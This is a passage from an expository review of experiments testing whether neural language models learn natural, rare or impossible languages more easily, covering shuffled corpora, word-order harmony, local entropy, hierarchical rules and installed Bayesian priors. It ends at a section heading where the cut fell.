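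Training settings may matter too. Kallini and Yang used warm-up, a common precaution in which adjustments to the network start very small and gradually increase, but Ziv and colleagues did not. Kallini and colleagues got the same ranking with three lengths of warm-up but never trained without it. If training goes badly, a model may learn how frequent words are and little about their order. Its perplexity curves for a text and any rearrangement of it would then nearly coincide. The models of Ziv and colleagues must have learned something about word order, since swapping neighbouring words usually made the text harder for them to predict. A grammar test such as verb agreement would show how much they learned, but the researchers reported only perplexity.

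Chance could also have had more influence on their results. The project took about 81 hours of computing at about an hour per model, which matches one run for each of the 81 original and altered texts. When two curves nearly coincide, a single run may put either of them lower. If many pairs were this close, real languages would win close to half of the comparisons even if the models slightly preferred them.

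Ziv and colleagues listed tokenisation, warm-up and other settings as possible reasons for the disagreement, but did not test them separately. They argue that if learning curves are a good guide to a model's biases, such details should not change the results, as long as the setup is reasonable. This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about transformers in general from one configuration, though it does not show which of the two configurations is better.

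Mitchell and Bowers may have found no difference because they tested their networks only after 40 passes through the text, by which time a difference in learning speed could have disappeared. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on artificial languages in which related symbols stood at various distances. The model learned the languages with longer distances more slowly, but eventually predicted them just as well.

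Later experiments have not settled the matter. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2's average surprisal at the end of training was 2.19 times as high for reversed text as for natural text, a far larger gap than Kallini found. But the paper's figures imply that each model trained for fewer than 200 steps and that the number of steps differed between languages. Bowers and Mitchell cite a 2024 study by Xiaoliang Luo, Michael Ramscar and Bradley Love in which models did equally well on forward and backward scientific text.

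### Difficulty that any learner would have

Some of the altered languages would be hard for any learner, with or without human biases. The clearest case is the random shuffle, which has no word order to learn, as Bowers and Mitchell point out.

The shuffles by length follow a rule, but each sentence length has its own word order. A learner who hears sentences of 5 to 40 tokens has to learn 36 unrelated orders, so Bowers and Mitchell regard the result as many languages at once. Yang and colleagues add that GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it has no information about a sentence's length, and hence its word order, until the sentence ends. Each model predicted its own shuffle better than the shuffles other models had trained on, so the models learned part of the rule. But nobody on either side would have expected such a language to be as easy to learn as English.

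*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) extends this argument, attributing any differences Kallini and colleagues found to the computational complexity of the altered languages. This explanation is less convincing for the local shuffles, which apply one short, fixed rule to every sentence. Swapping neighbouring tokens is about as simple as a rule can be, yet the swapped text was harder than the original in 11 of Yang's 12 languages and eight of Ziv's nine, the most consistent result in the dispute. Kallini and colleagues attribute the difficulty of such languages to a preference for information locality, since shuffling moves related words apart. But swapping neighbours also cuts across phrases, so this result alone cannot show whether the model is sensitive to distance or to phrases.

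### Counting words or following phrases

The counting languages are most relevant to structure dependence, the universal that excludes counting rules. But Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, argues that the experiment did not test this universal. The marker stands next to the verb in the control language and four words away in word hop, so the two languages differ in distance as well as in counting. Human languages often link words that are far apart, and linguists claim that they do so by referring to phrases. A fair test would compare two languages that both separate the marker from the verb, one by counting words and the other by placing the marker at the end of a phrase.

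Hunter suggests placing the marker at the end of the verb's object:

| Counting rule (word hop) | Phrase rule |
|---|---|
| He clean his very messy bookshelf S | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

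People should find the phrase rule more natural than the counting rule. A language model might not, because the phrase rule makes the marker's distance from the verb depend on the length of the object, whereas the counting rule keeps it at four words. Hunter told Quanta Magazine that he expects the phrase rule to give networks more trouble. If he is right, GPT-2 learns a rule that people supposedly cannot acquire more easily than one that they can, and comparing the counting rule with a rule that puts the marker next to the verb would not reveal this.

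The counting language of Ziv and colleagues has the same gap, since its control also has the marker right after the verb. A more recent experiment has it too. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers learned natural text more easily than locally shuffled text, but not more easily than text with a marker four words after each verb. This contradicts Kallini's result for word hop, at least in direction. It doesn't show how the models would have treated a phrase rule at the same distance.

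The missing corpus would be hard to build, because a program would have to find the object of every verb in millions of sentences, and linguists disagree about where some of these phrases end. It would also have to drop sentences without a suitable phrase. Hunter's alternative is to keep the original control and count four words from the place where "will" or "can" would stand, which gives "He always clean his messy S bookshelf". That position is easier to find, but the marker in the control always follows a verb, while the counted marker may follow any kind of word. The control could then be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to phrases. By January 2025, Kallini's team was planning a follow-up to Hunter's proposal. In December 2025, Kallini and Potts still listed as an open question which models, if any, would favour the phrase rule.

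## Training neural networks on rare and unattested patterns

Shuffling a sentence breaks up its phrases, so shuffled text is a coarse test of a learner's biases. English with postpositions instead of prepositions keeps every phrase intact and is just as regular as ordinary English. If a network still learns it less easily, the network has a preference like the one linguists find in the world's languages. Researchers can also compare such preferences with how common the patterns are, which they cannot do with impossible languages because none of them occur. Verb-object languages with prepositions far outnumber those with postpositions, so researchers can test whether the more common combination is also easier for a network to learn. However, the expected differences are small, and flaws in the training text can easily produce differences of the same size.

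### Altering real text or inventing a grammar

Researchers build these languages in two ways. One is to alter a real corpus by rule, which keeps the vocabulary, meanings and odd constructions of real text. But a program that moves prepositions has to find the end of each noun phrase, and it sometimes fails. The altered text also keeps every feature that the rule leaves alone. If the program moves English verbs to the end of the clause but leaves the prepositions in place, a network may learn the result badly because of the mixture rather than the verb position itself.

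The other way is to generate sentences from an invented grammar. The researcher writes rules such as "a verb phrase consists of a verb and an object", gives each rule a probability and lets a program apply them at random. Reversing the order in one rule gives a second language, in which each sentence has a counterpart in the first language with the same probability. As with reversible alterations of real text, any difference in perplexity must come from the learner. However, the sentences mean nothing. In real text, "eat" makes "apples" more likely and "Tuesday" less likely, but an invented grammar usually has no such connections between words.

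### Early results

In *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019) rearranged the subjects, verbs and objects of English newspaper sentences into all six possible orders. In the subject-object-verb version, "The man eats the apples" became "The man the apples eats". They then removed a verb from each sentence and trained recurrent networks to predict whether that verb's subject and object were singular or plural.

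The networks were right about the subject 95.7% of the time in object-verb-subject order, which only about 1% of languages use, and 95.4% of the time in subject-verb-object order, which English uses. Their accuracy was only 90.6% in subject-object-verb order, the most common in the world. In that order the object stands between the subject and the verb, and the networks often relied on the wrong noun.

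To test for a bias towards recent words, Ravfogel and his co-authors trained networks on a language with subject-object-verb order, using only sentences that had no object. These sentences fit two rules equally well, that the subject comes first and that it is the last noun before the verb. When tested on sentences with an object, the networks were right 93% of the time if the object matched the subject in number, but only 60% if it did not. The networks had only a partial bias towards recent words, since a network that always used the nearest noun would have got nearly all of the mismatched sentences wrong. In other word orders, adding case endings removed most of the difficulty. Real subject-object-verb languages often have such endings, so the version without them may have been unusually hard.

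White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, pointed out that these altered texts kept the English order inside phrases, which could favour the English order of the whole clause. They generated 64 languages from a single grammar with six switches, each of which reversed the order in one kind of phrase, such as verb and object or adjective and noun. LSTMs, recurrent networks with extra machinery for retaining information, did about equally well on all 64 languages. Transformers did much worse on some than on others, but the ones they did worse on were not the ones that are rare among real languages. They did about as well on object-verb-subject languages as on subject-object-verb ones. Harmony, the use of the same head order across different kinds of phrase, did not consistently improve their performance either. For example,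 their perplexity went up when verbs and relative clauses followed the same head order.

### Networks with human-like limits

People have limited memories and build the structure of a sentence as they hear it. Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models*, tested whether networks with similar constraints would better match the frequencies of real word orders. They trained 23 types of model on a slightly modified set of White and Cotterell's languages and compared the models' perplexities with how often the same 64 word-order combinations occur in 1,616 real languages.

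Some of their models predicted the grammatical structure of each sentence along with its words. A top-down model predicts the type of each phrase before reaching its first word, while a left-corner model does so only after processing the first part of the phrase. Psycholinguists consider the left-corner strategy more human-like because it has difficulty with the same sentences people do, such as "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died".

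Left-corner models generally matched the real frequencies better than top-down models and models that predicted only words. Restricting memory, for instance by replacing LSTMs with simple recurrent networks, which retain less, also improved the match in most designs, but not in models that treated parsing steps as ordinary text.

None of the models reproduced the frequencies of the basic orders of subject, verb and object. Given how common each order is, object-verb-subject languages were too easy for the models and subject-verb-object languages were too hard. The match with real languages came mostly from other features, such as the position of adpositions and relative clauses within each basic order. Kuribayashi and his co-authors suggest that subjects tend to come first because people focus first on whoever is acting, a tendency the models lack.

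The comparison has two weaknesses. The models that predicted structure were given the correct structure of every training sentence, which children are not, so the extra information may have helped as much as the parsing strategy. The word-order frequencies are also based on counting every language once, which gives large language families a lot of weight. Correcting for this changed the proportions a great deal in Jäger and Wahle's analysis.

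### Longer sentences than before

El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, changed the test rather than giving their networks grammatical structure. They trained the networks on sentences of three to eight words in 96 invented languages, then tested them on sentences of up to 20 words. If common word orders are easier for the networks, perplexity should correlate negatively with word-order frequency.

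For simple recurrent networks, the correlation was 0.13 on short sentences and −0.43 on the longest ones. Their average perplexities for the six basic word orders ranged only from 39.7 to 41.0 on short sentences, but from 91.8 (subject-object-verb) to 118.0 (object-verb-subject) on the longest. A network can therefore learn several languages equally well from the sentences it has seen and still generalize to longer sentences better in some of them. LSTMs showed a similar but weaker change. For transformers, the correlation was instead −0.28 on short sentences and weaker on longer ones.

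Even a correlation of −0.43 means that frequency accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in perplexity. The rare object-subject-verb order was nearly as easy for the simple networks as subject-object-verb order. No type of network showed a significant correlation on sentences with one relative clause inside another.

A later study by the same researchers, *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026), added a construction that linguists generally consider the upper limit of syntactic complexity. Swiss German speakers can say the equivalent of "We Hans the house helped paint", meaning "We helped Hans paint the house". "Hans" belongs with "helped" and "the house" with "paint", so the two links cross. Researchers have found such sentences only in languages with subject-object-verb or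 verb-object-subject order, so the 32 invented languages used one or the other.

Some of the networks had a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. A stack works well for phrases nested inside phrases but poorly for crossing links, where items must be retrieved in the order they arrived. One version, the superposition stack, blends the results of all possible storage operations into a single memory. The other, the nondeterministic stack, stores the alternatives separately and can in theory handle more languages.

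Simple recurrent networks with a superposition stack, the less powerful design, had the lowest average perplexity, at 286, compared with 383 for the same networks without a stack and 316 for ordinary transformers. Common orders were also easier for them in all six tests that went beyond the training sentences, with correlations from −0.39 to −0.62. On the four tests of crossing links, common orders tended to be harder for transformers, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.58 for those without a stack.

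El-Naggar and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that limited memory can help learning. But the match with real frequencies did not depend on the stack, because simple recurrent networks without one also showed significant negative correlations in five of the six tests. Training was also unstable, and the same type of network could reach very different perplexities in five runs on the same language. This was especially true of networks with the nondeterministic stack, which may have done badly only because their training often went wrong. No network performed well on the crossing sentences, where average perplexities were in the hundreds, compared with about 33 on short sentences.

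### Preferences that reverse on real text

Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, give a reason to distrust results from invented languages. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on 192 invented languages. Perplexity was generally lower when more dependents came before their heads, as in Japanese. The largest effect was for relative clauses, which the transformers learned more easily before the noun, although about four times as many natural languages put them after it. Languages that put some dependents before their heads and others after had no particular disadvantage.

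The ranking of the basic orders depended on the amount of text. With 5 megabytes, subject-object-verb order was the easiest on average. With 10 megabytes, the three orders with the verb before the subject were the easiest and subject-verb-object order was the hardest.

They then examined existing models of the same general design, each trained on one of 68 real languages. Subject-verb-object and subject-object-verb languages were equally easy with 5 megabytes of text per language, but subject-verb-object languages were clearly easier with a gigabyte. Real languages differ in many other ways, so this doesn't mean that transformers favour that order. Arzt and colleagues attribute the advantage to the training data, perhaps because languages with plenty of text also tend to have cleaner text. They controlled for script, word structure and the resources available for each language, but had only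 a crude measure of text quality. Still, the preference for dependents before heads had disappeared, so a preference found in text without meaning is weak evidence about how a network learns a real language.

### Breaking harmony in English and Japanese

Altering a real corpus preserves its meanings, which invented languages lack. Xu and colleagues altered about 100 million words of English Wikipedia and the same amount of Japanese. English puts the head first in all five pairs they studied and Japanese puts it last, so reversing the order of one pair at a time gave five less harmonic versions of each language.

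The reversal relies on a parser, a program that marks the grammatical links between words. In "he was active in the RSP student wing", the parser should identify "was" as the head and everything after it as the dependent, so the altered sentence should be "he active in the RSP student wing was". The actual output was "he active was in the RSP student wing", in which only "active" has moved. When a head has several dependents, the reversal also flips their order, so that the nearest one stays nearest.

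Xu and colleagues checked 280 sentences in each language by hand. In the table, precision is the share of the program's swaps that were correct, and recall is the share of the necessary swaps it made.

| Pair | English example | English precision / recall | Japanese precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula and predicate | "was active" → "active was" | 59% / 54% | 55% / 55% |
| Auxiliary and verb | "has slept" → "slept has" | 96% / 96% | 73% / 83% |
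| Noun and possessor | "roof of the house" → "of the house roof" | 80% / 80% | 81% / 81% |
| Verb and object | "read the book" → "the book read" | 74% / 73% | 86% / 82% |
| Adposition and noun phrase | "from Tokyo" → "Tokyo from" | 79% / 82% | 86% / 89% |

Many of the errors were minor, like the one with "active", and the checkers gave the altered sentences average scores above 4 out of 5. Earlier studies of altered corpora had reported no such checks.

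Testing both English and Japanese helps distinguish a bias toward harmony from a simpler bias toward putting heads last. A model with only the simpler bias should learn English with postpositions more easily than ordinary English, and Japanese with prepositions less easily than ordinary Japanese. A bias toward harmony should make both altered languages harder to learn. The comparison text for each language had no punctuation, because the altered versions had none.

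The researchers used two transformers, GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and LTG-BERT, which fills in missing words. They trained each model three times on every language, with 12 passes through the text each time. By the end, perplexity was significantly higher than normal in only one of the ten altered languages, English with objects before verbs. However, the test could easily have missed small differences, because it compared only six pairs of scores per language and could reach significance only if all six differed in the same direction.

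Over the whole of training, ordinary English had significantly lower perplexity than all five altered versions, so the models learned the altered English more slowly. Japanese showed no such difference. The results for the two languages may differ for reasons unrelated to harmony. Japanese is written without spaces between words, so changing the word order also changes how the text divides into tokens. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on altered versions of several languages and found that the structure of a language's vocabulary strongly predicted how surprising the altered text was, but it made little difference whether the original had free or fixed word order.

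Because perplexity can obscure how well a model has learned a single rule, Xu and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the altered order. A model trained on English with postpositions should assign a higher probability to "Tokyo from" than to "from Tokyo". All the models did much better than chance, so they learned the altered rules. But across training, the models of ordinary English and Japanese were correct more often in all ten comparisons. On a wider range of grammatical tests, most of them unrelated to the altered rule, the models of the ordinary languages did significantly better in six of the ten.

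The statistical tests overstate the strength of these results. For eight of the ten pair tests, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below one in a trillion, but this calculation treats 12 successive measurements of the same model as independent evidence. A model that is behind after five passes will probably still be behind after six. The consistency of the results across both languages and all five pairs is more convincing.

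Parser errors are a more serious problem. Ordinary English uses prepositions almost everywhere, but the altered version contains some phrases that the program failed to change or changed wrongly. Any learner would take longer to learn a rule that its evidence sometimes contradicts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such noise might explain their findings partly or even entirely, but they note that final perplexities were mostly similar, which suggests that the altered text was about as predictable as the original.

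The auxiliary version of English provides some further evidence that parser errors don't explain the results. The program made about 96% of those swaps correctly, and models trained on ordinary English still did significantly better on the sentence pairs. A stricter control would be English with all five pairs reversed. It would contain more parser errors but would be harmonic again, so a model with a real preference for harmony might learn it more easily than a version with one reversed pair. The results are tentative evidence that these networks favour harmony, which Xu and colleagues think makes a domain-general explanation of the human preference more likely.

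### Five orders of the noun phrase

Greenberg's Universal 20 lets researchers test languages that are unattested rather than just rare. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang and colleagues rearranged the noun phrases of English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese into five orders and trained GPT-2 on each version.

| Order in "She enjoyed … a lot" | Found in real languages |
|---|---|
| the three fantastically interesting books | Many |
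| the three books fantastically interesting | Many |
| the fantastically interesting books three | Few |
| books three the fantastically interesting | None |
| fantastically interesting three books the | None |

Perplexity did not separate the attested orders from the unattested ones in any of the four languages. It was higher in a control version that ordered each noun phrase at random, so noun phrases made up enough of the text for changes in their order to affect perplexity. More surprisingly, all five fixed orders had lower perplexity than the original text, though the difference was significant only in English.

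The alteration itself probably caused this. Real English has exceptions to its usual order, such as "a beautiful five days", and the program removed them by forcing every noun phrase into the same pattern. Even English rearranged into its own usual order was slightly easier to predict than the original. Alteration made the text more regular here but probably less regular in Xu's corpora. Either effect could hide a preference of the network or be mistaken for one.

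Yang and colleagues also ran a more specific test. They paired each original sentence with its altered version and measured how often each model gave the higher probability to the version that matched its training. They then subtracted the altered model's score from the original model's, so a positive result means that the original model applied its own order more reliably. For example, scores of 98% for the original model and 95% for the altered model would give a result of 0.03.

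For the two unattested orders, the result was positive in all four languages. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that GPT-2 generalises less well from orders that no language uses. This evidence is limited, because in English and Chinese the result was positive for all five orders, including the one both languages normally use. Any contrast between attested and unattested orders therefore comes from Italian and Portuguese, where results for the attested orders were mixed. The altered texts also depended on a parser, whose mistakes would make the altered models less consistent, much as in Xu's experiment.

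### Meanings of determiners

Networks can also learn what words mean if researchers pair sentences with situations. In 2019 Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik trained LSTMs to judge whether sentences with determiners like "every" and "most" were true of a series of objects. They compared pairs of meanings, one that obeyed a proposed universal and one that broke it. The networks learned "at least four" faster than "at least six or at most two". If "at least four" is true, adding more objects of the right kind cannot make it false, and simple determiners in real languages are generally consistent in a similar way. The networks also learned "at least three" faster than "the first three", which depends on the order of the objects as well as their number.

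Conservativity made no difference to the networks, which learned "not all" and "not only" equally fast, although only "not all" is conservative. These are essentially the two meanings that Hunter and Lidz had taught five-year-olds. "Not all girls are on the beach" is true if there is a girl somewhere else, and "not only girls are on the beach" is true if someone on the beach isn't a girl. In both cases the network has to detect a single kind of object, and nothing makes one kind easier to detect than the other. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggested that conservativity may come from the way grammar combines a determiner with its noun, rather than from how easily people learn the meanings.

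## Which properties of neural networks produce their preferences

Nobody designed GPT-2 to learn ordinary English more easily than shuffled English. If it does, the cause must lie in its architecture, its training task or its initial weights. Researchers have looked for the cause by measuring what the languages that are harder to learn have in common, and by changing the training task or the initial weights while keeping the rest of the network the same.

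### Why distance should not matter to a transformer

Kallini and colleagues attributed the difficulty of shuffled text to a preference for information locality, since shuffling separates words that predict one another. People might have this preference because their memory is limited, and recurrent networks might have it because each new word changes their summary of the text.

A transformer's central operation, attention, compares the current position with all the earlier ones at once, so a word 200 places back is as accessible as the last one. The network gets word order only from position signals, which it has to learn to use. McInnerney and colleagues are therefore surprised by a locality bias in transformers. They suggest that the networks may be sensitive to something other than distance that tends to change when related words move apart.

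Testing for such a bias requires a measure of locality that is separate from how unpredictable a language is overall. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, propose m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who can see only the previous m − 1 symbols:

Hₘ = −Σ p(c) Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c)

Here c runs over all sequences of m − 1 symbols, p(c) is the relative frequency of c, and y runs over everything that can follow c, including the end of the string. Except for how it treats string boundaries, this is the quantity hₙ that Futrell and Hahn use to calculate predictive information.

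Two tiny languages illustrate the measure. Every string contains either "salt" and "pepper" or "bread" and "butter", together with either "knife" and "fork" or "cup" and "saucer". The words in each pair are adjacent in one language, as in "salt pepper cup saucer", and interleaved with the other pair in the second, as in "salt cup pepper saucer". Each language has four equally likely strings, so both have a total entropy of 2 bits. The table shows the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees only the previous word (m = 2).

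| What comes next | Adjacent partners | Interleaved partners |
|---|---|---|
| Second word | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Third word | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Fourth word | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| End of string | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Average (2-local entropy) | 0.25 bits | 0.75 bits |

Someone who could see the previous two words would predict both languages equally well overall. A learner that uses all the earlier words should find the interleaved language no harder, unless something makes the nearest words easier to use.

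### Local entropy and difficulty

Someya and colleagues altered about 200,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, using versions of Kallini's shuffles and reversals. They used several different random shuffles and ended up with 124 corpora, including the original. Every alteration was reversible and preserved the length of each sentence, so total entropy was the same for every corpus. They trained an LSTM and a transformer five times on each corpus.

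Original English had the lowest local entropy for every value of m tested. For m = 4, it was 2.92 for the original, 2.98 for reversed text, about 3.7 for text shuffled in groups of three, and 4.60 for the shuffles by length. These values accounted for about 92% of the variation in how well either network predicted new text. The estimates for English are probably rough, because most sequences of three words are rare even in millions of words of text.

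Reversal hardly changes local entropy, since adjacent words stay adjacent. This may be why Kallini and colleagues found reversed English much closer to its control than most of the shuffled languages were to theirs. It also means that if people cannot learn a reversed language, a locality bias could not explain why.

Almost all the altered corpora were random shuffles, which both separate related words and break up phrases. The second experiment avoids this problem by using languages with no phrases. Someya and colleagues generated them with probabilistic automata, each a set of states connected by arrows. At each step, a program follows an arrow at random to the next state and writes the symbol attached to that arrow. They built 225 random automata with 16 to 32 states and 32 to 64 symbols, and trained both networks on 20,000 strings from each.

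Someya and colleagues could calculate the exact surprisal of a perfect predictor for these languages. Subtracting it from the network's surprisal leaves only the part caused by imperfect learning. This excess was larger for languages with higher local entropy, in both networks and for every m from 2 to 5. It was also larger for transformers than for LSTMs. They acknowledge that these results are correlations. Random automata can differ in many ways, so another property that varies with local entropy might be responsible.

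### Slower learning with the same result

McInnerney and colleagues used a stricter design, in which related symbols are always the same distance apart. Their alphabet has six letters and wraps around, so "a" comes after "f". Each sentence combines the output of several generators, which produce letters in groups of three. A generator picks the first letter of each group at random and reaches the other two by fixed steps through the alphabet. One generator might always move one letter forward, giving "abc" or "def", and another might move two letters forward, giving "bdf" or "ace".

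Suppose the first generator produces "abcdef" and the second produces "BDFACE". (The capitals are only for the reader, as the network receives the same six letters from both.) The control language puts the two sequences end to end, giving "abcdefBDFACE". The other language interleaves them, giving "aBbDcFdAeCfE". Neighbouring letters always come from different generators and contain no information about each other, so the nearest useful letter is two places back. With nine generators, the nearest useful letter is nine places back, and any stretch of nine letters looks completely random. Total entropy stays the same, because each interleaved sentence is a rearrangement of a control sentence.

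The researchers made eight such pairs of languages, using two to nine generators, and trained GPT-2 on each language three times with about 80 million letters of text. By the end of training, its average surprisal was within 1% of the theoretical minimum for every language. But GPT-2 took longer to learn the interleaved languages, and the delay generally grew with the distance. For long periods it did no better than guessing on these languages, which never happened with the controls.

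This design removes one possible explanation of the earlier results. In real text, most related words are close together, so a network gets far more practice with short distances than with long ones. Here each language has only one distance, and GPT-2 still learned the languages with longer distances more slowly. However, interleaving also makes the links between related letters cross, and more of them cross as the number of generators increases. Crossing links might be hard to learn for reasons other than their length.

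Someya and colleagues found lasting differences between languages, whereas McInnerney and colleagues found only a delay. More practice with short distances could explain the discrepancy. The amount of text could also explain it, since Someya's networks trained on only about 5 million tokens of English and may not have finished learning the harder versions.

A bias that only slows learning may not explain a universal, because if all learners still hear enough of a language to master it, they pass it on intact. Such a bias can change a language if people stop learning, or become models for younger learners, before they have mastered it. It could also affect constructions so rare that nobody hears many examples. If a network learns a language slowly, that is evidence of a bias, but whether the bias would make the language rare depends on how much of it each generation hears.

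### The role of left-to-right prediction

McInnerney and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeBERTa-v3, a transformer that fills in missing symbols using the text on both sides. It learned the interleaved languages about as quickly as their controls, with no clear trend as the distance grew. The researchers suggest that GPT-2's locality bias may come from predicting text from left to right. People also hear sentences in order, so they and GPT-2 could share a bias for the same reason, even though GPT-2 retains access to earlier words.

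But DeBERTa-v3 differs from GPT-2 in architecture as well as task. It represents a symbol's position separately from its identity, whereas GPT-2 adds the two together. This seems to matter, because BERT and RoBERTa, two older fill-in models that also add them together, never did better than guessing on these languages. The fill-in task is also easier here, because a model that sees both sides can usually work out the first letter of a group from the other two, while GPT-2 can't predict it. To isolate the effect of left-to-right prediction, researchers would have to train the same network on both tasks.

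### Rules about phrases or about word order

Networks that prefer nearby words may not prefer rules based on phrases, so researchers test for the second preference separately. They train networks on sentences that fit both a hierarchical rule and a linear one, then see which rule the networks apply to new sentences. The usual test is Chomsky's example of English questions, where the hierarchical rule moves the main-clause auxiliary to the front and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary. Both rules turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" But for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

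In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) tested recurrent networks on turning statements into questions. Every architectural feature they varied affected which rule the networks followed, including features with no obvious connection to phrases. But only networks that processed sentences as trees of phrases consistently favoured hierarchical rules, for both questions and verb tenses. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers, too, strongly preferred linear rules, and attributed their success with real grammar to the size of their training sets.

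Later work showed that these preferences depend on how long training lasts and on the training task. In 2023, Murty and colleagues found that transformers trained as language models began to follow the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had learned their examples perfectly. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training tasks on English and German questions, passives, verb tenses and subject-verb agreement. Only language modelling, in which the network predicts each word from the words before it, consistently led to hierarchical rules.

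In one of the other tasks, the same type of network read the statement and the question in the same order as in language modelling. The one difference was that training adjusted the network only for its errors on the question. In the example about the dogs, a language model learns from its predictions of all 21 tokens, while the other network learns from only the last ten. The statements must therefore contain something that favours the hierarchical rule. Agreement is a plausible candidate. To predict "does" after "My walrus who doesn't sing", a network has to connect the verb with "walrus" across the clause in between, and the hierarchical question rule needs the same connection.

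Ahuja and colleagues attribute the preference to simplicity. They wrote grammars for the agreement sentences, some built from phrases and some that produced words in sequence, and compared them using Bayes' rule with a prior that favoured short grammars. A phrase grammar can define a noun phrase once and use it wherever one occurs, while a sequential grammar often has to repeat the same rules. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when a phrase grammar had the higher posterior probability, but did not on one dataset where a sequential grammar was more probable.

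This weakens Chomsky's argument that general pattern-finding would lead to the linear rule. That rule may be simpler for questions alone, but the simplest grammar that covers both questions and statements may use phrases. A general preference for simplicity could then lead a learner to structure dependence.

However, the trained networks still contained the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues could make a network follow either rule by removing selected parts of it, and both versions were present throughout training. The training sentences were also artificial, with a small vocabulary and tens of thousands of statement-question pairs. When Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on real speech to children in 2023, the networks' questions were closer to the linear rule than to the hierarchical one. Predicting every word may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for hierarchical generalisation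 in these networks.

### Installing a Bayesian prior

Researchers can also deliberately give a network a bias and see what it changes. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, began with a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For example, the rule "an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B" allows "ACF" and "ACCCB". The prior gives higher probability to languages whose rules need fewer parts.

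To transfer this prior to an LSTM, a program draws a language from the prior, copies the network and trains the copy briefly on some strings from that language. It tests the copy on other strings from the same language, then adjusts the original network's weights so that a future copy would do better. After 25,000 rounds, the original network can quickly learn languages of this kind. The procedure worked less well with transformers. McCoy and Griffiths use it only as a tool and don't suggest that people acquire their biases this way.

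An earlier Bayesian program could learn 56 formal languages from few examples. On the same languages, an LSTM with random initial weights needed about ten times as many examples as the program, while an LSTM with an installed prior needed nearly as few as the program. The LSTM with the prior learned each language in at most five minutes, whereas the program sometimes took days.

McCoy and Griffiths also checked that they had given the network the intended prior and not just a generally useful starting point. When they removed repetition, as in "one or more Cs", from the rules the prior could use, the network became much worse at learning languages that needed repetition. Removing a device that makes two parts of a string match had a similarly specific effect.

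The prior made much less difference to learning English. After training on 8.6 million words that parents said to their children, the network with the prior had a perplexity of 19.66, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary LSTM. In a 2023 preprint of the same study, McCoy and Griffiths reported larger differences with less training text. A small network trained on about 270,000 words had a perplexity of 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it.

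The network benefited most clearly on constructions related to the prior. It was better at recognising that "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", which repeats a type of phrase, is grammatical. Its surprisal also fell more when a sentence occurred twice in a row, as sentences often do in speech to children.

Jeffrey Bowers objected in *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* that these simulations do not show rapid learning of English. With Mitchell, he added that the installed prior does not make language models much more data-efficient. The full-corpus results support him, since the improvement was about half a percent. Even with the 11% improvement on less text, the network's English was poor. But this prior concerned languages with at most ten symbols and contained nothing about nouns, verbs or subjects, so its small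 effect on English is little evidence about what a richer prior could do.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that McCoy and Griffiths's method gives a network a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data for as long as it learns. The method only sets the network's starting weights, and ordinary training then adjusts them only to fit the data. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through small sets of examples. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the networks predicted their training strings better but new strings worse, whereas a Bayesian learner would not change its conclusions after rereading the same evidence.

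They also criticised the original test because it considered only the 25 most frequent strings of a language. In one language, every string consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network had a perfect score on that test. But it predicted the end correctly only for strings with up to 38 As, and for longer strings it predicted the end too early. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself and would be right for any number of As.

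This failure shows that the network has not learned the exact rule that the original prior would favour. It doesn't make the network less human-like, because people might also lose count well before 38. Researchers who install a bias this way need to test separately what the network has acquired and whether the bias survives further training.

### Training on grammatical structure first

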